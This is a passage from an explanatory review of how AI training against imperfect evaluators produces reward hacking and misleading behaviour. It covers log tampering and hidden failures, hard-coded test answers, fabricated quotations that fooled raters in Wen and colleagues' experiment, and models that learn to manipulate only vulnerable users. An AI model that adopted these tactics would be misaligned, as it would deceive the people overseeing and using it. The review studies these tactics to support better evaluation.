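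The person can err in either direction. The overestimation error E⁺ of an attempt is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs on the same terms. Lang and colleagues use their averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly best one:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average E⁺ is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is higher too. It looks better partly because people overrate it more.
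- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ is lower than the reference policy's and its true value J is lower too. It corrects people's doubts at the expense of the work.

One of their examples shows both. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The person sees only a log. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can also request a detailed log, which shows that the installation succeeded, but the person would rather not read it.

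Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 points more than stopping after Python, a failure loses 1 point, and so does a detailed log of a success. A trusting reader who sees a silent log is 90 per cent sure that NumPy is there and values the log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. A suspicious reader is 10 per cent sure and values it at 0.5.

| What the agent does | True average value | As the trusting reader sees it | As the suspicious reader sees it |
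|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log. An agent trained by the trusting reader instead learns to stop, which is deceptive inflation, because the reader takes silence as a sign of success and stopping never risks a visible error. An agent trained by the suspicious reader learns to produce the detailed log, a failure called overjustification. In simulations with an artificial human and the same success rate and two levels of trust, standard RLHF learned these two policies.

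*When Your AIs Deceive You* generalises the example in its main theorem. Suppose that each history determines what the person sees, that the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and that the truly best policy isn't the best-looking. Then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, J_obs − J equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher, its average E⁻ lower, or both. A higher average E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower average E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

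"Deceptive" here does not imply intention. The definition refers only to errors and values, and the agent that stops after Python has made no claim to anyone. The reader errs because they don't know how the agent behaves. If the reader reasoned perfectly and knew the exact policy, J_obs would equal J, because they would know that this agent always stops and that its silent logs carry no information.

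The paper's other main example involves tampering. The agent has to install CUDA, software for graphics chips, and can add a command that discards error messages the log would show under its original settings. Lang and colleagues treat a hidden failure as another state of the world that produces a blank log, so their theorem covers both tampering and blind spots. If an open failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, the agent learns to hide failures unless the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a blank log conceals a failure.

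The reader's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. If the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop. But if the reader is 90 per cent sure that silence conceals a failure, the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway, because the reader would probably mistake stopping for a hidden failure.

The theory does not cover messages from the agent, because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world. It therefore excludes an AI that manages somebody's savings and falsely assures them of a profit. It arguably covers an evaluator who has too little time to check an output, if "observation" means what the person takes in rather than what is on the screen. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, as evidence that feedback from such evaluators leads to deceptive behaviour.

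### Effort and unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang model evaluation with incomplete rubrics. They adapt a 1991 result from economics by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Besides limited effort and incomplete coverage, the model assumes that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, that effort on any one aspect has diminishing returns, and that the agent acts as if maximising a weighted sum of the aspects.

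The agent therefore puts too little effort into the uncovered aspects, and the work is worth less overall. The proof uses the ratio of each aspect's weight for the agent to its weight for the developer, which is lowest for the uncovered aspects. If the agent put at least as much effort into an uncovered aspect as the developer would choose, it would have to put more than the developer would choose into the aspects with higher ratios, and its total effort would exceed the budget.

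Suppose a repair to the payments function has three equally important aspects: correct fees, correct refunds and readable code. The agent has 100 units of effort, the quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score influences the agent's behaviour as much as the developer's real wishes do. The developer would spend a third of the effort on each aspect, for a total value of 17.3. If the tests cover only fees, the agent spends 67 units on fees and 17 on each of the others. The measured quality rises by 41 per cent, but the total value falls to 16.3.

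The distortion is certain within the model, but in this example it reduces the value by only about 6 per cent. The theorem does not give the size of the distortion, and Wang and Huang report no experiments. They also acknowledge that aspects often improve together. If careful work on fees makes the code easier to read, for example, readability suffers less than in the model.

They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The theorem supports this only if hacking is defined broadly enough to include ordinary neglect, such as students skipping topics that won't be in the exam. It doesn't predict that an agent will hard-code answers or hide failures.

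A second result concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does each pair of interacting tools, so the number of aspects grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, twenty tools create 115 aspects and forty create 430. A developer who runs three checks per tool would cover 52 per cent of the aspects with twenty tools and 28 per cent with forty. Coverage eventually falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

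If one judge scored the whole result and weighed every aspect as the developer does, the agent would have no reason to neglect any of them. Such a judge fails only if some aspects don't affect the score or count for too much or too little. Wang and Huang object that a single score loses the most information because it carries only one dimension of feedback. This isn't convincing, because the agent's incentives depend on which aspects influence the score.

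### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Software offers the best measurements of the gap between passing a check and being good, because a project's maintainers can review the code that its tests accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, and almost all had passed the benchmark's tests.

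The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so they were inconsistent or had changed their standards. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of this human rate. The adjusted rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

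The reasons for rejection correspond to different blind spots in the tests. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests didn't cover the faulty behaviour. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and the tests measure neither.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study doesn't show that training caused the gap. If it had, one might expect the gap to widen from one model to the next. METR estimated that it widened by about 10 points a year, but the estimate fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

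An earlier and smaller comparison found a larger gap. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on 18 real tasks from two large projects. METR staff reviewed 15 of the resulting changes by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work. The changes that passed the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average. These tasks were much larger, with human solutions changing over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample.

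Maintainers have blind spots too, so their approval doesn't guarantee quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects accepted 73.5 per cent of the AI-written restructurings it studied. Many of the accepted changes introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, often while removing old ones. Some introduced possible security problems that nobody visibly discussed. The reviewers may have considered these and judged them harmless, but they left no record. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) suggests one reason reviewers might miss problems. AI-written code is often compact and regular, so a reviewer who looks mainly for needless complexity may find nothing wrong, and checking tools tuned to human code may overrate it.

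### Graders that reward the wrong features

Reward models have similar gaps, and researchers can measure them by changing one feature of an answer at a time. The benchmark in *HARVE* contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the legal and compliance questions, two attorneys prepared the good answers with help from language models, and another model rewrote each answer to include a single kind of flaw while keeping its length and structure. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs. Where polished writing concealed errors of fact or logic, they did not score the good answer higher in 12 to 29 per cent of pairs.

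A grader that didn't notice a flaw would be guessing, so it should score near 50 per cent. Some scored far lower. When the flawed answer was missing appropriate caveats, one model preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time, which means it registered the change and rewarded it. A system trained on its ratings would learn to remove caveats.

The line between exploiting a blind spot and manipulating beliefs is unclear here, because unwarranted confidence is a cue that makes the grader's judgment worse. As with the four-thousand-line rewrite, the fresh-judge test can't determine which it is.

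### More observations, held-out tests and assisted evaluators

When evaluators can't check an output because they see too little, the remedy is to show them more. A small addition can be enough, as with the white lines in the robot's scene. Where full observation takes a lot of time or money, evaluators can examine a few cases thoroughly and the rest less closely.

Lang and colleagues instead propose leaving the evaluators' view as it is and correcting for what they can't see. Given a model of how a reader interprets a silent log, the training method can infer what the reader values from the reader's choices. They tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the agent found the best policy in three. The choices contain enough information to recover the reader's true values in the NumPy example, but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the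 same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. There, the choices reveal only an average of the reader's values for the two outcomes. One of the three successes was a case like this, and the researchers attributed it to luck. The method also needs an accurate model of what people believe, which nobody has for real evaluators.

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which play no part in its reward, catch code that fits only the visible tests. They catch less if they come from the same source as the visible tests. Twenty more tests with positive amounts would expose a table of stored answers, but not the fault that affects only refunds. The tests also stop being held out once developers use the results to choose between models, because selection then favours models that pass them, however they do it.

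Evaluators who lack time or skill can get help from another AI system, for example by having it write tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) found AI-written tests comparable to human ones on four measures. But tests that are good on average may still miss errors in the code they check. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model context may rest on the same mistaken assumptions. An agent that forgets to handle refunds when it writes a function will probably also forget to test for them. The paper recommends basing tests on business requirements and boundary cases, and having people review them.

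### Does closing one gap move the fault to another?

Wang and Huang compare the usual response to reward hacking to whack-a-mole, where each fix leads to a new exploit in some aspect that nobody was monitoring. If this always happens, better checks achieve little. We can test this claim with their own model. The table adds a check for refunds to the earlier example with three aspects.

| What the score covers | Effort on fees | Effort on refunds | Effort on readability | Total value |
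|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's ideal | 33 | 33 | 33 | 17.3 |
| Fees only | 67 | 17 | 17 | 16.3 |
| Fees and refunds | 44 | 44 | 11 | 16.7 |
| Fees and refunds, with refunds weighted five times too heavily | 10 | 88 | 2 | 14.1 |

Adding the new check does shift some effort away from readability, but the work as a whole improves. It gets worse only when the new check is weighted far too heavily, which might happen if developers overreact to an embarrassing failure. The model therefore supports the claim that fixing one fault moves faults elsewhere, but not the stronger claim that repairs are pointless.

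When a developer closes a loophole, the agent sometimes finds another exploit and sometimes behaves as intended. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned rewards for damaging enemy units. Some units had regenerating shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Another agent, which played Pokémon and earned rewards for seeing new screens, stood watching animated flowers and water. After its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent explored the map as intended.

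The repair in *HARVE* also gives mixed evidence about displacement. A reward model of this kind computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features. *HARVE* estimated which combinations of features made the model overrate certain kinds of flawed answer and removed their contribution to the score. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21 points on average. Accuracy on the other flaws rose in five of the eight models and fell slightly in three. Four models became worse at recognising polished but faulty writing, two of them by nearly 5 points. These figures come from a fixed set of answers, however, and displacement concerns what happens when a system trains against the repaired grader.

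The outcome of such training should depend on the next-easiest way to get a high score. Once the white lines showed depth, holding the hand in front of the object no longer looked like a grasp, so the robot had to find another trick or learn to grasp the object. If grasping was easier to find than any remaining trick, training would favour it. Closing gaps therefore works best on tasks that the system can almost do honestly. If a task is far beyond its ability, exploiting almost any remaining gap is easier than doing the task, so the system will tend to move from one gap to the next until the evaluator has closed them all.

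## Persuading the evaluator of something false

An evaluator with accurate readings and enough time to study them can still approve bad work because of what the system writes about it. The payments reviewer did this after reading the false story about the card network. If such stories raise the score, training makes them more common, as it does with faults that nobody notices.

### Deception, manipulation and intent

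Many definitions of deception include a condition that belief manipulation lacks, which is that the deceiver means to mislead. Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, give a formal version for AI systems. A system deceives someone about a claim if:

- it intentionally causes them to believe the claim,
- the claim is false, and
- the system doesn't believe the claim itself.

They define intention and belief by how a system acts. Roughly, a system believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true and would act differently if it learned otherwise. It intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting, so that it would have less reason to act that way if the effect were certain anyway. If the payments agent would have left out the story about the card network for a reviewer who was already sure that 25 cents is the right fee, then it told the story in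 order to convince the reviewer.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour results from reasoning or planning about that influence. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also tell the truth, for example by telling you about real recent crashes to keep you off a plane.

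Other authors do not require intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, considers only whether a system's signals produce false beliefs and actions that benefit the system. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses a similar definition, which it acknowledges is broader than the ordinary one for people. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues for keeping intent. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit to it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and denies it, but it doesn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

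| Definition | Intent required? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, in Ward and colleagues | Yes | A false belief that the system doesn't share |
| Deceit, in Shkolnikov | Yes | Output that misrepresents what the system knows, in pursuit of an objective |
| Deception, in *AI Deception* | No | A false belief that leads people to act to the system's benefit |
| Deception, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* | No | A false belief, which the system induces covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide |
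| Belief manipulation | No | A false judgment that the evaluator would otherwise have got right |

The coin machine would count as manipulating an investigator who believed its denial. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out why a score is wrong, because the investigator's mistake has the same cause and remedy whether or not the machine intended it. Intent is also hard to establish. As Carroll and colleagues point out, several formal tests for it require the system's model of the world and its utility function, which are hard to extract from a language model.

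Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition that leaves out intent also covers a system that misleads someone once, by accident, while trying out random behaviour. But such accidents matter in training, because a false explanation that a model first produced by chance becomes a habit if raters keep rewarding it.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead people when nobody sets out to train them to. In most earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive, trained them on bad behaviour or used rewards designed to be hacked. Wen and colleagues wanted to study ordinary training, with people checking the results.

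The study used two tasks. In the first, the model answered a two-option question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The wrong option was the one that had attracted the most votes from earlier readers. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of programming problems. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

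The reward in training came from three different graders:

- A *task-specific* reward model for the questions imitated people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments. Those people had worked without a time limit.
- A *general* reward model for the questions learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

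The researchers chose the two-test programming reward to resemble a human check. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between the full set of tests and the raters.

The researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. They then showed people outputs from before and after the training without saying which were which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dismissed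 raters who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Each group judged outputs for 250 problems, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
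| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They tried just as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

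Wen and colleagues also trained models on an accurate reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed all the tests. On a sample of 160 problems, correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that errors in the reward caused most of the increase in false approvals. But the comparison is harder to interpret for the questions than for the programs, because the accurate reward gave the model no reason to write good explanations. Its explanations were often unconvincing, so raters chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. They may have approved fewer wrong answers partly because they doubted all the answers.

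Finally, the researchers tried to detect misleading programs with a *probe*, a small classifier meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3 per cent on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a certain phrase appeared. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On the programs from Wen's model, the probe did little better than guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had no internal signal that its programs were wrong or the probe was measuring a different signal.

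### Two different ways to fool a rater

The false approvals in the two tasks look alike in the table but arise differently. For the questions, the researchers counted false approvals only where the models were wrong both before and after training. Each question had only two options, so both models must have defended the same wrong answer. The passage was also the same, so only the argument had changed, which makes this very close to the fresh-judge test. With the general reward, evaluators approved wrong answers 47 per cent of the time with the argument from before training and 70 per cent with the one from after.

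Raters' comments show why the trained model's arguments persuaded them. On a question about how redirecting funds to open-access journals would affect publishing, the untrained model offered general reasoning for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with made-up quotations full of figures about economic returns, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed it was correct. In other cases, the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that didn't settle the question. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or gave evidence for the other option, which helped raters catch its mistakes. Training removed these flaws, so the model's arguments misled people partly by being more consistent.

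The programming results fit blind-spot exploitation better. The program changed, the model made no false claim about it, and nobody interfered with the tests. Raters approved a wrong program because it passed the three to five tests they thought to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests, while the earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the APPS tests. Running all 34 or so tests would have exposed both programs, which is what the extra-reading test requires.

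Readability makes this less clear-cut. The trained model used fewer helper functions and more tangled loops, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. It also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A tangled program can mislead someone who would have found the fault in a tidy one, which is the same problem the four-thousand-line rewrite raised. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to pass a couple of easy tests and the tangled code was a by-product, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of readability.

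### Objections and a failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, looked at the experiment's code and concluded that the training was far from ordinary. They found two problems in the question-answering task:

- Neither reward model could see the passage. Each received the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it had almost nothing to go on except how convincing the argument sounded.
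- During training, the answering model saw only the first 482 tokens or so of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, it judged that 86 to 89 per cent did not.

The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and gained little by giving it. Its accuracy was about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent afterwards, roughly the same as guessing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered about 98 per cent of the questions with the same letter, either A or B. In the notation of the small model, the grader received the message *m* but no reading *o* that could contradict it, so training could improve only the message.

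Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be surprised if these problems explained most of the result.

They then repaired the training for the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward rose too, so at least some of the higher reward came from more correct answers.

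It isn't clear which change made the difference. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking only to the missing text, but their own control run doesn't support this. In that run, they again withheld the passage from the grader and shortened it for the model, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy fell back to about the level of guessing, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but something else must have contributed to the original decline in accuracy.

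The replication also didn't test the main human result. Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget for only a few runs and didn't repeat the study with raters. A model whose accuracy stays flat while its reward rises may still be writing more misleading arguments, and only a study with human raters could show whether it is. The task-specific reward and the programming task also have not yet been rerun with the repairs.

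In a reply printed with the fuller version of the critique, Wen's team defended the missing passage as part of the design. They argued that real raters with little time can't check every answer against a long document, so a grader without the document simulates their situation. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that nobody had told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier experiments Wen's team cites gave their judges help, such as a tool that marked genuine quotations. A commenter on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, added that the original paper presents its training as standard practice and that later papers have cited it that way.

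The critique is right that the experiment gives little evidence about how often models mislead graders when both have the information they need. The experiment does give good evidence that training against a grader who can't check the facts produces arguments that fool people who can check only some of them. The human raters had three minutes and the passage, so they could look up quotations, which a grader without the passage can't do. The trained model still misled them. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in released products that learned from their users' feedback.

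### When users supply the feedback

A user who clicks a thumbs-up button usually knows less about an answer's quality than a paid rater does, and may have reasons to like a bad answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by another model, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and a booking assistant. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users where this earned better ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were open to such behaviour, the models learned to recognise those users and treated the rest properly.

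A made-up example shows why training favours manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose honest replies earn an average rating of 0.6 from all users, while manipulative ones earn 0.9 from the vulnerable 2 per cent and 0.1 from everyone else. A model that manipulates everybody averages 0.116, so training would soon stop it. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable users averages 0.606, slightly more than the 0.6 it would get by being honest with everybody. The company would hardly notice the difference in its satisfaction figures. Someone who reviewed a hundred randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

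Only some of this behaviour is belief manipulation. A booking assistant that hides a failed booking gives its user a false belief about its work and gets a higher rating as a result. A companion that encourages a user's harmful habit may be giving the user what they asked for, and the user may understand the reply accurately. The companion exploits the gap between what users approve of and what is good for them, much as a model can exploit an incomplete rubric.

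Williams and colleagues tried more safety training and used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Filtering gives a relative advantage to behaviour that the filter misses, just as penalising the hacks a monitor catches favours the hacks it misses.

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people, or easier in different ways, so the study shows what training can produce but doesn't measure the risk to actual users. The opportunity for manipulation also depends on the period over which the system collects its reward. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommendation system can't make someone addicted with a single suggestion, but one that optimises over many suggestions may be able to. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for a single rated reply has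 less opportunity to manipulate a user than one rewarded for keeping that user for a year.

### Flattery and the power to persuade

Flattery is the best-known way models please the people who rate them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research on it. Sharma and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF tend to agree with users at the expense of the truth, partly because raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Later studies found models that complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time, or that took either side of a moral conflict depending on who was telling the story. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

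Whether flattery counts as belief manipulation depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer already thinks, wrongly, that fees should always round down, and the agent agrees. The reviewer would have approved code that rounds down anyway, so the agent has exploited an existing mistake. If the reviewer was unsure and the agent's agreement settled the matter, it counts as manipulation because it changed the reviewer's judgment. Praising the reviewer's insight also counts if it makes the reviewer less careful. Studies of flattery rarely separate these cases, which would require recording what people thought before they read the answer.

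Some studies measure changes in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who gave conversational agents hidden incentives and found that users' beliefs changed in the short term after ordinary requests for advice. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

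This ability matters because training will find and reward a false explanation much sooner if it works half the time than if it works once in a thousand attempts. But an ability to persuade becomes a habit of misleading evaluators only if the evaluator's verdict affects training, persuasion raises the score with less effort than good work does, and the evaluator can't check the claim. A donation study tests none of these conditions. It also provides little evidence about persuading people of something false, since a canvasser who talks someone into giving to a good cause may not have caused any false belief.

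Conversely, a model that is only modestly persuasive can still mislead an evaluator who is short of time. Wen's question-answering model had only seven billion parameters and ranked far below the best persuaders, but it learned to mislead educated adults. These raters had three minutes with a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read.

### Can a model grader be persuaded?

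The evaluator is now more often a model. A false report that fools a person may also fool a model, but researchers disagree about whether fooling a model counts as persuasion.

The argument for treating a grader as having beliefs is that it responds to what a message means. In *Gaming the Judge*, for example, invented progress swayed the judges much more than a competent tone did. Under Ward's behavioural definition, a grader could count as believing that a task is finished if it passes the task when it reads that claim and fails it otherwise. Graders that learn from people may also share people's weaknesses. Wen's model was trained against reward models, and its arguments then persuaded people who had played no part in its training.

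The case for treating the grader as a measuring instrument is that its errors can be irregular in ways that beliefs don't explain, and that engineers can sometimes fix them without giving it reasons. *HARVE* tested reward models on answers that cited fake or unsupported authorities. In one set of tests, the smallest of the eight models preferred the sound answer 34 per cent of the time, the second-smallest 94 per cent and the largest 98 per cent, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. The researchers raised the smallest model's accuracy on all such answers from 57 to 81 per cent by changing some of its weights, without explaining to it that the authorities were false.

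Wang and colleagues add that replacing human raters with an AI judge still leaves errors in the score. The score then reflects the judge's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and preferences for certain kinds of language, and the trained model can learn to exploit these.

The two views mostly agree on how to classify cases. If removing a misleading message makes the grader judge correctly, the message caused the error, and the case counts as belief manipulation whatever happens inside the grader. The message doesn't change the grader's weights, so it hasn't tampered with the grader unless later training uses the wrong verdict as data.

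The two views suggest different precautions. Someone who thinks of the grader as a believer will look for messages that would convince a person, and may miss a phrase that raises the score although no person would find it persuasive. Thinking of it as an instrument leads to testing it with many small variations of the same answer, as *HARVE* does, which can find both kinds of fault. The instrument view is therefore safer for an engineer, although it explains less well why invented progress works better than a confident tone.

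### Blind judging, evidence checks and debate

The most direct fix is to judge the outcome without showing the evaluator what the system said about it. The payments reviewer would see the code and the test results but not the agent's report. The accurate reward in Wen's experiment worked similarly because it ignored any argument. It led to a much smaller rise in false approvals than the flawed rewards did, but it also led to poor explanations.

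Blind judging isn't possible when the message is itself the work being graded, as with a legal opinion. Even when the two are separate, an honest report may contain facts that the reviewer needs. One compromise is to delay the verdict. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which shows the evaluator the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. For example, a user told that a camera has every feature they want might see a simulation in which they discover that it doesn't. The method works only as well as the simulation, and a system that could influence the simulation would have another measurement to tamper with.

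An easier repair is to check the evidence in the message. A program can compare each quotation with the source and mark those that don't match word for word. This would have exposed the invented quotations about open-access journals, but not the misleading use of genuine fragments in other arguments. The instructions in Chandna's repaired training describe such a tool, and accuracy rose, but the researchers made several changes at once and didn't measure the tool's contribution. The same kind of check could catch an invented court case, but it wouldn't detect a missing caveat, because there is nothing to look up.

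Debate adds an opponent, who has a reason to expose false claims to a judge who knows less than either side. In Wen's experiment, a single adviser argued for one answer and nobody replied. The evidence on debate comes largely from the same set of reading questions, and the results differ:

- Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a debate of two turns didn't help people answer hard questions.
- Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let human debaters argue at greater length. Judges who couldn't read the story were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser, who was arguing for the wrong answer half the time.
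- Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, with a tool that verified their quotations. Human judges reached 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without any help, and model judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48.

Length and quotation checking may explain why the later debates did better, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This suggests that skill in arguing can favour the truth when both sides have it, but their debaters could read the whole story, and each question had a definite answer in the text. Wen and colleagues caution that most methods of assisting evaluators have not been tested on the kind of subtle, misleading errors that their own models learned to make.

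An opponent also has to know enough to object. In Wen's question-answering task, the model usually saw about a tenth of the passage during training. For most questions, two such models could not have quoted the lines that settled the answer, however long they debated.

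## Whether the system knows that the judgment is wrong

A debater can expose a false claim only if it knows the relevant facts, and the same limit applies to any method that tries to get the truth from the system that did the work. In the SmartVault, the predictor represents that the diamond is gone, so an honest reporter could tell the owner. If a coding agent has never represented the fault in its handling of refunds, it can't report the fault even if it is honest.

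Here, "knowing" something means only that the system's internal calculations represent it. The three relevant facts are that the work is bad, that the evaluator will accept it anyway, and why the evaluator will get it wrong. A system may represent only some of these.

### What each route requires

An agent that plans to alter a test program has to predict what the altered program will print, so it needs a model of how the program works. It usually needs some idea of the real outcome too, because it would have little reason to tamper if it expected its repair to pass the original test. Similarly, an agent that wants to fake a camera image of a safe diamond has to know what a safe diamond looks like. An agent that plans to tamper therefore tends to have the knowledge it would need to report honestly.

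An agent can exploit an evaluator's blind spot without knowing that the judgment is wrong. If the evaluator doesn't check refunds, training rewards a repair that fails on them as much as one that works, and the agent doesn't need to represent the difference. A persuasive style can develop in the same way. If raters approve answers full of statistics, training makes statistics more common, whether or not the model represents them as false.

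A system can tamper with the evidence without knowing that the resulting judgment is wrong. In Lang's example of the CUDA installation, the agent learns to add a command that discards error messages because blank logs earn better ratings. It could learn this form of tampering without representing that an installation has failed. An agent that rewrites the comparison in every test program may also know that the tests will pass but have no view on whether its code works.

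An agent can also exploit a blind spot knowingly. If it stores a table of the right fees for twenty test amounts, it has to represent which amounts the tests use, and it probably also represents that other payments will get the wrong fee.

A system that persuades an evaluator to make a wrong judgment may or may not know that the judgment is wrong. If it lies, it knows, because under Ward's definition the deceiver doesn't believe the claim. But the payments agent might have learned the false rule about card networks from its training text and believe it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who trusts his linesmen when they make a mistake about an offside. The referee is honest, even though he is wrong, because he reports what he thinks is most likely.

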